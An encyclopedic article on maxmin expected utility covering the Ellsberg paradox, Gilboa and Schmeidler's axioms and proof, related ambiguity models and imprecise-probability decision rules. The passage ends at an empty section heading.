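# Maxmin expected utility: Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for decisions with a set of priors

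## The Ellsberg paradox and the maxmin rule

Maxmin expected utility, or "maxmin", is a rule for choosing between options when the evidence does not support any one probability distribution. A person who follows it uses a set of distributions, scores each option by its lowest expected utility across the set, and chooses the option with the highest score. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preference in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), which appeared in a journal in 1989.

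The rule keeps most of the vocabulary of the older theory it departs from. A state is one complete way the uncertain facts could turn out. An act is an option, described by the outcome it gives in each state. For example, taking an umbrella keeps you dry if it rains and leaves you carrying it unnecessarily if it does not. A prior is a person's probability distribution over the states before further evidence arrives.

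Subjective expected utility, the standard rule, needs one prior. It multiplies the utility of an act's outcome in each state by the probability of that state, adds up the products, and ranks acts by the totals. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave this rule its best-known foundation by proving that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy seven postulates chooses as though maximising expected utility under a unique prior. As Moscati explains in *Ellsberg 1961* (2024), a history of the debate, this theory derives a person's probabilities from their choices. For example, someone who would rather win $100 if it rains than $100 if it is sunny must think rain is more likely.

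### Two urns

Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that when the evidence is highly ambiguous, many reasonable people deliberately make choices from which an observer could not infer any probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler start from his two-urn case. Urn A contains 50 black balls and 50 red ones. Urn B contains 100 balls, each black or red, and the subject learns nothing about the proportion. The experimenter will draw one ball from each urn. Bet AB pays $100 if the ball from urn A is black, and bet AR pays $100 if it is red. BB and BR are the same two bets on urn B. There are four states, one for each pair of colours, and every bet pays $100 in two of them and nothing in the other two.

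Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. In symbols, AB = AR > BB = BR.

Suppose a person with these preferences had a single prior, and let *p* be its probability of black from urn B. All four bets have the same prize, so the person would prefer one bet to another only if it had a higher chance of winning. Preferring AB to BB then means that *p* is less than one half. Preferring AR to BR means that 1 − *p* is less than one half, so *p* would also have to be more than one half, which is impossible.

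Changing the utility function does not resolve the paradox, because the argument assumes only that $100 is better than $0. Ambiguity aversion, the preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones, is therefore different from risk aversion. A risk-averse person might value bet AB at $45, although it pays $50 on average. If that person also values the other three bets at $45, they have no preference between the urns. Another person might value AB at $50 and BB at only $40, which shows ambiguity aversion without risk aversion.

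According to Moscati, Ellsberg put hypothetical bets to colleagues and seminar audiences, and gave them time to reconsider once they saw the conflict with Savage's postulates. This was not an experiment in the modern sense. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu did not violate the postulates, Howard Raiffa tended to but felt guilty about it, and Jacob Marschak violated them cheerfully. Savage was among those who kept their preferences after considering the conflict. A minority had the opposite preference, choosing urn B for both colours. Those choices are also impossible to reconcile with a single prior, and Ellsberg considered them no less reasonable.

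### The formula

Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the majority pattern as follows. The subject has too little information about urn B to form one prior, and so treats a set of priors as possible. Being averse to uncertainty, the subject judges each bet by its minimum expected utility over the set. Write C for the set of priors, *u* for the utility function and *f*(*s*) for the outcome of act *f* in state *s*. The score of *f* is then

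V(*f*) = min over P in C of Σₛ P(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*))

and the person prefers *f* to *g* exactly when V(*f*) is greater than V(*g*).

Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and the subject thinks the chance of drawing black from urn B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Bet | Expected utility if *p* = 0.4 | If *p* = 0.5 | If *p* = 0.6 | Score (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
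| AR | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| BB | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| BR | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The scores reproduce the usual preferences, including the ties. They can do so because the minimum for BB falls at the prior where black is least likely, and the minimum for BR falls at the prior where black is most likely. BB's score of 0.4 means that this person would swap it for a bet on a third urn with exactly 40 winning balls in 100, but would refuse if that urn had only 39.

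Urn B bets score lower as the set of priors widens. If the chance of black runs from ½ − *w* to ½ + *w*, each urn B bet scores ½ − *w*. At *w* = 0 there is only one prior, so the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility and all four bets tie. At *w* = ½ every composition of urn B is possible and both urn B bets score 0.

If the set contains every distribution over the four states, including those under which urn A never yields a black ball, each act's score is its worst payoff. Every bet pays nothing in some state, so every bet scores 0, and the preference for urn A disappears. Moscati reports that Ellsberg rejected the worst-outcome criteria of the 1950s for this reason. To reproduce the paradox, the set must respect what the subject knows about urn A while allowing a wide range of probabilities for urn B. That range must also extend to both sides of 0.5. An interval from 0.55 to 0.7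 gives BB a score of 0.55, which beats urn A's 0.5.

The idea of judging by the worst case predates 1986. Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, from a 1950 book on statistical decisions, tells a statistician to make the largest possible expected loss as small as possible. Loss is utility with the sign reversed, so this is the same as making the smallest possible expected utility as large as possible. Wald thought the criterion reasonable when a prior does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish it from minimax regret, a variant that Savage discussed, which minimizes the largest shortfall from the best result another act would have given. They also credit the statistician Cedric Smith, who in 1961 proposed intervals of priors and tried to derive them from the odds at which a person will bet.

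Ellsberg also came close to the maxmin rule. He observed that people who do not expect the worst still act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies. In his 1961 article, an act's score is a weighted average of its expected utility under a best-estimate distribution and its minimum expected utility over a set of reasonable distributions. With a weight of 0.8 on an even split in urn B and 0.2 on the worst composition, BB scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4. Maxmin gives the same score with the interval from 0.4 to 0.6.

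### Do people choose this way?

Maxmin cannot represent the minority who prefer urn B for both colours. Under any one prior the chances of black and red add up to 1, so their two minimums over a set cannot add up to more than 1, and they cannot both exceed one half. A more flexible rule, alpha-maxmin, allows for such people by counting the best case as well:

score of *f* = α × (lowest expected utility over C) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over C)

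Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives maxmin. With α = 0.4 and the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on urn B scores 0.52 and beats a bet on urn A. Moscati traces this kind of weighting, over a set of distributions, to 1951 work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz.

Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested alpha-maxmin on choices much richer than bets on urns. Their data come from an experiment that David Ahn and colleagues published in 2014, in which 154 subjects each made 50 portfolio choices. In each round, subjects spent a budget on three assets whose prices changed between rounds. Each asset paid one token in only one of three states. Subjects knew that state 2 had probability 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 was split between states 1 and 3. A subject who buys equal amounts of assets 1 and 3 gets the same payoff in either of those states, and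 so avoids the ambiguity. Someone who keeps doing this as the two prices move apart gives up cheap tokens to avoid the unknown probabilities.

Only 20 of the subjects made choices that fit any sensible utility function exactly across all 50 decisions, and none fit expected utility exactly. Dembo and colleagues score how closely each subject's choices fit each model. They shrink all of a subject's budgets by the same proportion until some utility function of the model's form ranks every actual choice at least as high as everything still affordable. The score is the largest fraction of the budget at which this works. A score of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0.9 means that, if the model is right, the subject wasted up to a tenth of the budget.

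The test compares expected utility with two simple models, alpha-maxmin and probabilistic sophistication. Probabilistic sophistication keeps a single prior (here one third for each state) and assumes that people prefer better chances of higher payoffs, but it doesn't require them to average utilities by probability. None of the multiple-prior models under study can score above a ceiling set by the most permissive model that treats states 1 and 3 alike and is consistent with the known probabilities.

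| Model | Subjects scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Subjective expected utility | 28.6% |
| Alpha-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 44.8% |
| Better of the last two, subject by subject | 50.0% |
| Ceiling for multiple-prior models | 68.2% |

Alpha-maxmin fitted 66 subjects better, probabilistic sophistication fitted 69 better, and the two tied for 19. For some subjects the difference was large. One, who bought nearly equal amounts of the two ambiguous assets round after round, scored 0.660 under expected utility and 0.852 under alpha-maxmin.

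A model that allows multiple priors always fits at least as well as one that allows only a single prior, so some of its better fit could come from flexibility alone. Dembo and colleagues checked this with simulated subjects who followed a single prior and made random errors. Allowing multiple priors improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated ones with the same single-prior score, which is good evidence that ambiguity attitudes affected the real subjects' choices. Yet expected utility fit no worse here than in a parallel experiment in which 168 subjects knew that each of the three states had probability 1/3, so unknown probabilities did not make people's choices more erratic.

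The aversion was mild. When the set contains every possible split between states 1 and 3, α = ½ is equivalent to expected utility with equal thirds, and the average fit peaked at an α just above ½. Nearly all subjects had a best-fitting α below 0.65. The average score dropped to between 0.62 and 0.65 near α = 1, which corresponds to maxmin.

That result counts against maxmin only with the widest possible set of priors. Dembo and colleagues prove that, in this experiment, any α of one half or more is equivalent to pure maxmin with a narrower set. For example, an α of 0.6 over all possible splits ranks portfolios exactly as maxmin does when the probability of state 1 ranges from about 0.27 to 0.40, so the choices fit both descriptions equally well. The typical ambiguity-averse subject therefore behaves like a maxmin chooser whose priors stay fairly close to equal thirds.

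Other experiments separate the two rules, and maxmin does worse in them. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, studied more than 500 participants and found ambiguity aversion for gains of moderate likelihood, but not generally when the bets involved losses or lower likelihoods. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, used movements in stock indices instead of urns. Their subjects avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses.

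Maxmin can account for only half of that pattern. Suppose an urn holds balls of ten colours in unknown proportions, and a person can bet on one colour or take a bet with a known 10% chance of winning. The ten minimum probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so no set of priors lets maxmin rank all ten colour bets above the known one. Alpha-maxmin can do so with α = 0.6 if every composition is possible, because each colour bet then scores 0.4. With the same α, a bet on any nine of the ten colours also scores 0.4, far below a known 90% chance, which matches the aversion people show for likely gains.

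Maxmin with a narrow set of priors describes how a sizeable minority of people choose among fairly likely gains. It cannot describe someone who prefers a long shot with unknown odds to one with known odds.

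## The 1989 theorem: axioms, proof and what the set of priors means

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved which preferences the maxmin rule can describe. They listed conditions on a person's ranking of acts and showed that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when it matches the ranking by minimum expected utility over some set of priors. The person need not have such a set in mind.

### Acts that give lotteries

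Savage's acts give an outcome, such as $100, in each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler use a framework Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, in which an act gives a lottery in each state. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities, and a plain outcome is a lottery with one possible result. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so its value does not depend on any unknown probability.

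Lotteries make it possible to mix acts. In each state *s*, the mixture α*f* + (1 − α)*g* gives the lottery *f*(*s*) with probability α and the lottery *g*(*s*) with probability 1 − α. This is like waiting until the state is known and then tossing a weighted coin to decide which act pays out.

Urn A no longer needs its own states, because a bet on it is a constant act that gives a 50% chance of $100 whatever is drawn from urn B. The only remaining states are black and red.

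The drawback of this convenient framework is that it takes some probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived every probability from choices. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, removed that dependence by deriving maxmin for acts that yield plain prizes, although their axioms are much harder to read. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms also require people to maximise expected utility whenever the probabilities are known, and many people do not. In the best-known counterexample, the Allais paradox, people choose a sure gain over a larger but only likely one, then switch to the larger one when both probabilities shrink in proportion. Laeven and Stadje (2026), in *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity*, therefore build a version of maxmin that also allows people to distort known probabilities.

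### The six axioms

The notation *f* ≥ *g* means that the person finds *f* at least as good as *g*, *f* > *g* means that they strictly prefer *f*, and *f* = *g* means that they are indifferent. The number α lies strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are consistent | *f* ≥ *g* or *g* ≥ *f*; if *f* ≥ *g* and *g* ≥ *h*, then *f* ≥ *h* |
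| Certainty independence | Mixing two acts with the same constant act leaves their ranking unchanged | For every constant *h* and every α: *f* > *g* exactly when α*f* + (1 − α)*h* > α*g* + (1 − α)*h* |
| Continuity | No act is infinitely better or worse than another | If *f* > *g* > *h*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*h* > *g* > β*f* + (1 − β)*h* for some α and β between 0 and 1 |
| Monotonicity | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall | If *f*(*s*) ≥ *g*(*s*) for every *s*, then *f* ≥ *g* |
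| Uncertainty aversion | Mixing two equally good acts never gives a worse act | If *f* = *g*, then α*f* + (1 − α)*g* ≥ *f* |
| Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent between all acts | *f* > *g* for some *f* and *g* |

Four of the six axioms are standard. The other two, certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, replace Anscombe and Aumann's full independence axiom, in which *h* can be any act.

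Urn B shows why full independence must be dropped. The subject who thinks the chance of black could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 values the bets on black (BB) and on red (BR) equally, at 0.4. A half-and-half mixture of BB and BR gives a 50% chance of $100 whichever color is drawn, so it is equivalent to a bet on urn A, worth 0.5. Mixing BR with itself just gives BR, worth 0.4. Full independence would require the two mixtures to tie because the original bets do. The first mixture is worth more because BR hedges BB by paying when BB does not, and mixing BR with itself provides no such hedge.

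A constant act cannot hedge a bet because it adds the same amount in every state. If the subject mixes each bet half-and-half with a sure $100, both rise to 0.7. Certainty independence therefore allows hedging to have value, and uncertainty aversion requires that hedging never hurt. Gilboa and Schmeidler also argue that certainty independence is easier to accept because people can picture mixing with a constant act more readily than mixing with an arbitrary one.

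### The theorem

A preference over acts satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function *u* on lotteries and a non-empty, closed, convex set C of priors such that

*f* ≥ *g* exactly when V(*f*) ≥ V(*g*)

V is the maxmin score over C, as before, except that *u*(*f*(*s*)) is now the expected utility of the lottery that *f* gives in state *s*. With infinitely many states, the sum in V becomes an integral, and the priors need only be finitely additive, meaning that probabilities add up over any finite number of mutually exclusive events.

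The utility function *u* is unique apart from the choice of its zero and its unit. The set C is unique if non-degeneracy also holds. If it fails, *u* is constant, so every set of priors fits equally well.

"Convex" means that C contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" means that it includes its own boundary. Both properties are as much conventions as findings. A subject who considered only the priors 0.4 and 0.6 would score every act the same as one who considered the whole interval between them, because an average of two priors never gives an act a lower expected utility than both of them. Their choices would therefore be the same, and the theorem represents both subjects by the whole interval.

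*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) reports that C contains only one prior exactly when the person satisfies full independence. A weaker condition is enough, namely that the person never strictly prefers a half-and-half mixture of two equally good acts to the acts themselves.

### How the proof works

The easy direction of the proof shows that a maxmin chooser satisfies the axioms. Under each prior, the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the expected utilities of its two parts. Its minimum over C is therefore at least the same weighted average of the two parts' separate minimums, so a maxmin chooser satisfies uncertainty aversion. The other axioms are just as quick to check.

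The hard direction of the proof derives *u* and C from the axioms. On constant acts, certainty independence is the same as the independence axiom that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for lotteries, so *u* exists by their theorem.

Every other act then gets a score through a certainty equivalent. By monotonicity, an act *f* is no better than the best lottery it gives in any state and no worse than the worst one. By continuity, some mixture of those two lotteries is as good as *f*. The score of *f* is the utility of that mixture.

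Now replace each act with its list of utilities, one for each state. BB becomes (1, 0) and BR becomes (0, 1). Monotonicity makes two acts with the same list equally good, so the score depends only on the list. Write I(*a*) for the score of list *a*. It has four properties:

- Raising an entry never lowers the score. This is monotonicity again.
- Multiplying a list by a positive number *k* multiplies its score by *k*. For *k* below 1, mix the act with a lottery of utility 0 and apply certainty independence. Larger *k* follows by running the argument backwards.
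- Adding a constant *c* to every entry adds *c* to the score. This also comes from certainty independence, by mixing with a constant act.
- I(*a* + *b*) ≥ I(*a*) + I(*b*). If *a* and *b* have equal scores, this follows from uncertainty aversion applied to a half-and-half mixture. If they do not, add a constant to the lower one until they tie, use the first case, and subtract the constant again.

For urn B, I(1, 0) + I(0, 1) = 0.8 but I(1, 1) = 1. The missing 0.2 is the value of the hedge.

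The remaining step is to find the priors. Any list *b* with a positive score can be rescaled so that I(*b*) = 1. D₁ is the set of all lists that score more than 1, and D₂ is the set of all lists that lie, entry by entry, at or below some mixture of *b* and the constant list 1. The first three properties imply that nothing in D₂ scores more than 1, so the two sets do not overlap. Since both sets are also convex, the separating hyperplane theorem gives a set of weights for the states such that the weighted sum is at least 1 for every list in D₁ and at most 1 for every list in D₂.

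These weights form a probability distribution. They add up to 1 because the constant list 1 lies both in D₂ and on the edge of D₁. None is negative, because a list in D₂ stays there when one of its entries is lowered, and if that entry's weight were negative, lowering it far enough would push the weighted sum above 1. Under this distribution, P*b*, the expected utility of *b* equals the score of *b*, and no list has an expected utility below its own score. This supporting prior gives black a probability of 0.4 for BB and 0.6 for BR.

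Gilboa and Schmeidler collect the supporting priors of all lists with positive scores, add every average and every limit of them, and call the resulting set C. No prior in C gives a list an expected utility below its score, and the list's supporting prior gives exactly that score. The score is therefore the minimum expected utility over C. Adding a constant extends the result to lists with zero or negative scores.

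For uniqueness, suppose that two different sets represented the same preferences, and that one contained a prior P missing from the other. Separation would give an act whose expected utility under P is lower than its minimum over the other set, so the act would have different scores under the two sets. But the act has a certainty equivalent, which is a constant act, and constant acts have the same score under every set of priors. The act's two scores would therefore have to be equal, which is a contradiction.

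### Choquet expected utility

Schmeidler had already proposed a different rule in 1982. He imagined two coins, one that people have tested extensively and found fair, and one that nobody knows anything about. A single prior gives heads a probability of one half for both coins, although only the tested coin's probability rests on evidence. Schmeidler replaced the prior with a capacity ν, whose values need not add up as probabilities do. A capacity assigns each event a number from 0 to 1, with 0 for the impossible event and 1 for the certain one, and an event never gets a lower number than any event it contains. For the unknown coin, ν(heads) and ν(tails) might both be 0.4, although ν(heads or tails) is 1.

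Ordinary averaging does not work with such numbers, so Schmeidler used an integral due to the mathematician Gustave Choquet. It starts from the act's lowest utility and adds each step up, multiplied by the capacity of the event that the person gets at least that much. For three utilities *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ ≤ *u*₃,

score = *u*₁ + (*u*₂ − *u*₁) · ν(at least *u*₂) + (*u*₃ − *u*₂) · ν(at least *u*₃)

This rule agrees with maxmin when the capacity is convex. A capacity ν is convex if ν(E) + ν(F) ≤ ν(E or F) + ν(E and F) for all events E and F, and its core is the set of all priors that give every event at least its capacity. Schmeidler proved that for a convex capacity the Choquet score is the minimum expected utility over the core. He also proved that a Choquet chooser satisfies uncertainty aversion exactly when the capacity is convex. With 0.4 for each colour in urn B, the core is again the interval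 from 0.4 to 0.6. With 0.6 for each colour, the capacity is not convex, and the Choquet rule describes people who prefer urn B for both colours, whom maxmin cannot describe.

Maxmin in turn covers cases that Choquet expected utility misses, because many sets of priors are not the core of any capacity. Suppose there are three states, and C contains the priors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and all their weighted averages. An act has utilities 0.5, 0 and 1 in the three states. Its expected utility is 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 under the first prior and 0.15 + 0.3 = 0.45 under the second, so its maxmin value is 0.45.

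The Choquet score uses each event's lowest probability in C as its capacity. The act yields at least 0.5 in states 1 and 3, which together have capacity 0.6, and it yields 1 in state 3, which has capacity 0.2. The score is 0.5 × 0.6 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.40.

This capacity is convex, so 0.40 is also the minimum expected utility over its core. The core is larger than C and contains (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which meets every lower bound and gives the act an expected utility of 0.40 but is not an average of the two original priors. In C, states 2 and 3 always gain probability together, but lower bounds on the probabilities of events don't require this.

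Gilboa and Marinacci give a realistic example in which someone learns only that state 2 is at least twice as likely as state 3. The maxmin rule can use the set of priors that satisfy this condition, but no capacity has that set as its core.

### Does C represent belief?

Gilboa and Marinacci point out that C is derived from choices, which depend on both information and taste. Somebody who bets on a coin as if heads had probability 0.5 may know that the coin is fair, or may know nothing about it and not mind. Similarly, a person whose information allows every composition of urn B may act on the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 because they are only mildly cautious. This explains why maxmin can look almost paranoid when none of the six axioms does. It looks that way if C is read as the set of distributions the person considers possible, because the person then seems to expect the worst of them every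 time.

Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that a representation theorem redescribes behaviour compactly, and that nobody can get from behaviour to belief by formal inference alone. C can understate how ambiguous a person's beliefs are, since alpha-maxmin over a larger set often produces the same choices. C can also overstate the ambiguity. For example, suppose there are three states and C contains all priors that give each state at least 0.2. An act's maxmin score is then 0.2 times the sum of its three utilities plus 0.4 times the lowest one. The score doesn't depend on which state gives which utility, so the person could equally well hold a single prior of one third on each state and give extra weight to the worst result. Nehring thinks there is a strong argument for attributing the single prior to the person in such cases.

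The obvious remedy is to include the information in the model from the start. *Attitude toward imprecise information* (Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues, 2008) had done this a year earlier. In its model, a person ranks pairs (P, *f*), where P is now a stated set of distributions known to contain the true one, and *f* is an act. For example, a bet on black is the same act whether the urn is known to be 50–50 or its composition is unknown, but P differs. The axioms for each fixed P resemble Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Two more axioms link the person's choices to P. Under the first, someone who knows the exact distribution maximises expected utility. Under the second, someone who would prefer *f* to *g* under every distribution in P also prefers *f* when told only that the true distribution is in P. Together, the axioms imply that the person applies maxmin to a set φ(P) that lies inside P.

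Further axioms fix its shape. The person finds a central distribution in P, called the Steiner point, and shrinks P towards it:

φ(P) = (1 − ε) × (Steiner point of P) + ε × P

The number ε measures aversion to imprecise information, from 0 (expected utility) to 1 (the worst case over all of P). If P allows every composition of urn B, the Steiner point is an even split, and ε = 0.2 gives Ellsberg's weighted average, with the chance of black ranging from 0.4 to 0.6. A person with ε = 1 who knew that the chance of black lay between 0.4 and 0.6 would use the same interval. An observer can tell the two people apart by changing their information and seeing how their choices change.

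This answers the complaint when the information does come as a set of distributions, but it creates a new difficulty. A person who is told nothing about an urn of black and white balls centres on one half for black. If the urn has four possible colours, they centre on one quarter for red, even though the probability of winning could be anything from 0 to 1 in both cases. Gajdos and colleagues accept that their model lets the person prefer the bet on black. Nehring objects that a response to ambiguity should not depend on how someone describes the problem. When he takes the set of reasonable priors as given and imposes that requirement along with his other axioms, the minimum has to run over the entire set. He adds that this does not make the chooser's beliefs pessimistic, because the belief is still the whole set and the worst prior only determines the act's score.

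### Weaker axioms and smoother rules

Certainty independence can also be criticized. Gilboa and Marinacci explain that it combines two demands. When two acts are each mixed with the same constant act, their ranking must not depend on which constant act is used or on how much weight it gets. The second demand is doubtful. With a 1% weight on the constant act, the mixtures are nearly as ambiguous as the original acts, but with a 99% weight they are almost constant, and a cautious person might reasonably stop worrying about ambiguity.

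Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, keep only the first demand. The resulting rule considers every prior but adds a penalty *c*(P) to the expected utility under P:

V(*f*) = min over all P of [ Σₛ P(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) + *c*(P) ]

P is less likely to determine the minimum when its penalty is higher. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside C and infinite outside it.

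Suppose instead that the penalty for urn B is 2.5 × (*p* − 0.5)², where *p* is the probability of black. BB then scores 0.4, with the minimum at *p* = 0.3, and the person prefers a known 45% chance of $100. If each bet takes effect only one time in ten and otherwise pays nothing, the known bet scores 0.045 and BB scores 0.049, so the preference reverses, which cannot happen under maxmin expected utility.

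In another special case, *c*(P) is proportional to the relative entropy between P and a reference distribution, which measures how far P departs from that reference. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent use this version in macroeconomics for agents who have one model of the economy but suspect it is only approximately right. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes this suspicion from ambiguity, where the person doesn't know which distribution in a set is correct but trusts that one of them is. Maxmin handles only ambiguity, since priors outside C never affect a score.

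The weaker axiom may still be too strong. In *A Test of (Weak) Certainty Independence*, König-Kersting, Kops and Trautmann ran an experiment and found behaviour that conflicts with both versions.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, start from the mixture of belief and taste in C. Imagine an economist who asks how a contract changes when the worker becomes more averse to ambiguity than the employer, while both keep the same information. In the maxmin model the economist would have to enlarge the worker's set of priors, and Klibanoff and colleagues point out that a larger set could equally well mean worse information. Their smooth model has a separate component for each. The person has a second-order prior μ, a probability distribution over the priors themselves, and scores an act by

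V(*f*) = Σ over P of μ(P) · φ( Σₛ P(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) )

Here φ is an increasing function (unrelated to the φ(P) of Gajdos and colleagues). The distribution μ represents information, and the shape of φ represents attitude. If φ is a straight line, the priors average into one and the person maximises expected utility. If φ is concave (it flattens as it rises), the person dislikes acts whose expected utility varies from prior to prior, just as a concave utility function makes people dislike risk.

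Suppose μ gives equal weight to a 0.4 and a 0.6 chance of black, and φ(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*)/*a*, where *a* measures ambiguity aversion. BB is worth as much as a known chance of about 0.46 when *a* = 10 and about 0.41 when *a* = 100. The value approaches 0.4, the maxmin score, as *a* grows without limit.

The smooth model requires a second-order prior, μ. Gilboa and Marinacci note that this is demanding, because the person must assign probabilities to probability distributions, a far larger space than the states. Maxmin was motivated by someone with too little evidence to support one distribution over two colours, and it is not obvious how that person would form a distribution over every possible composition of the urn. Klibanoff and colleagues derive μ partly from bets on which prior is correct, and such bets are hard to settle in practice. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive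 Uncertainty*, avoid such bets by deriving the smooth model from preferences over Anscombe–Aumann acts. They give particular attention to the case where the person believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution.

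## Imprecise probabilities: other decision rules and the problem of learning

The 1989 theorem derives a set of priors from choices, whereas statisticians and philosophers who work on imprecise probabilities start with the set and treat it as a description of belief. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the medical details of a 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators, and the estimates of his ten-year risk of heart disease ranged from 25% to 53%. He may have no good reason to settle on one figure. A theory of imprecise probabilities lets him believe only that the risk lies in that range, with 25% as his lower probability and 53% as his upper probability. Philosophers call the underlying set of distributions a credal set, while economists speak of multiple priors (Hill 2018, *Decision under Uncertainty*).

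### Lower previsions

The statistician Peter Walley gave the theory its standard form in a 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. A gamble yields some amount of utility, possibly negative, in each state. Its lower prevision is the highest price a person will pay for it, and its upper prevision is the lowest price at which they will sell it. For a bet that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 otherwise, these prices are the event's lower and upper probabilities. Someone with a single prior has one price for both buying and selling. Someone who thinks the chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6 will buy the bet at 0.4 or less, sell it at 0.6 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

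Gilboa and Marinacci report that James Dow and Sérgio Werlang applied this idea to finance in 1992. Suppose an asset gains 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and otherwise loses 1. The lowest expected value is −0.2 both for holding the asset and for selling it short. A maxmin trader who starts without risky holdings therefore stays out of the market at every price between −0.2 and 0.2, even if trading is free.

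Walley calls lower previsions coherent if they meet three conditions. Write L(X) for the lower prevision of gamble X.

- L(X) is at least the lowest payoff of X.
- L(*k*X) = *k*L(X) for every positive number *k*.
- L(X + Y) ≥ L(X) + L(Y).

Suppose someone would pay 0.2 for a bet on red and 0.3 for a bet on yellow, but no more than 0.4 for a bet that wins on either colour. These prices are incoherent, because buying the two single bets amounts to paying 0.5 for the bet on either colour. They do not, however, expose the person to a certain loss.

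A lower prevision is coherent exactly when it is the lower envelope of a closed convex set C of distributions, meaning that L(X) is always the lowest expected value of X over C. Each coherent lower prevision defined for all gambles corresponds to exactly one such set. The proof is essentially the second half of Gilboa and Schmeidler's, because the three conditions imply the four properties of their score I. An act's maxmin score is therefore the lower prevision of its utilities. Statisticians write Γ (Gamma) for the set and call the maxmin rule Γ-maximin, or Γ-minimax when they work with losses.

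Lower previsions compare a gamble only with a sure amount, so they do not settle every choice between two uncertain acts *f* and *g*. A person could compare L(*f*) with L(*g*), which is maxmin. Or they could ask whether they would pay something to exchange *g* for *f*. They would if L(*f* − *g*) is positive, which means *f* has higher expected utility than *g* under every prior.

### Three rules, one menu

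The second comparison leads to maximality, which Walley defended. It permits an act unless some other act has higher expected utility under every prior. E-admissibility, proposed by the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an act only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one prior. Suppose event X has a probability *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, and a person can choose a bet on X, a bet against X, or a sure 0.45. Each bet pays 1 or nothing.

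| Option | Expected utility if *p* = 0.4 | If *p* = 0.6 | Maxmin | Maximality | E-admissibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on X | 0.4 | 0.6 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| Bet against X | 0.6 | 0.4 | Rejects | Permits | Permits |
| Sure 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Chooses | Permits | Rejects |

Maxmin selects the sure 0.45 because either bet could be worth only 0.4. Maximality also permits it because neither bet is better under every prior. But whatever *p* is, one of the bets is worth at least 0.5, so no prior makes the sure amount best. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, considers this the main drawback of maximality. A defender could answer that the person knows one of the bets is worth more than 0.45 but not which.

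Suppose the menu also includes tossing a fair coin and betting on X if it lands heads and against X if it lands tails. This option is worth 0.5 under every prior. A person following maxmin switches to it, and maximality now rejects the sure 0.45, so maximality permits the same acts as E-admissibility. Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when a menu contains every such mixture of a finite list of options. However, the coin toss is worth 0.5 only if the person will keep the bet it selects. Once the coin has landed, that bet has a maxmin score of 0.4, so the person would prefer to exchange it for the sure 0.45.

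Maximality often leaves acts unranked, which differs from ranking them as equal. If the two bets were ranked equal, adding 0.05 to the bet against X in every state would make it the better one, but maximality still permits both. Mogensen counts it in the rule's favor that it imposes no preference where the priors disagree. Hill describes the trade-off in terms of Savage's postulates. Maxmin ranks all acts but violates the sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between two acts not depend on what they pay in states where they pay the same. Ranking acts by unanimity among the priors satisfies that principle but leaves the ranking incomplete.

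Someone with incomplete preferences can miss a sure gain when offers come one at a time. Suppose a seller offers the bet on X for 0.45 and then the bet against X for 0.45. Buying both costs 0.90 and returns 1 for certain, yet someone who applies maximality to each offer separately may refuse both, and a maxmin chooser who considers each offer separately will refuse both. Adam Elga argued from a case of this kind in 2010 that rational beliefs must be precise. Considering the two offers together removes the problem, because buying both is better than refusing both under every prior.

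### From unanimity to maxmin

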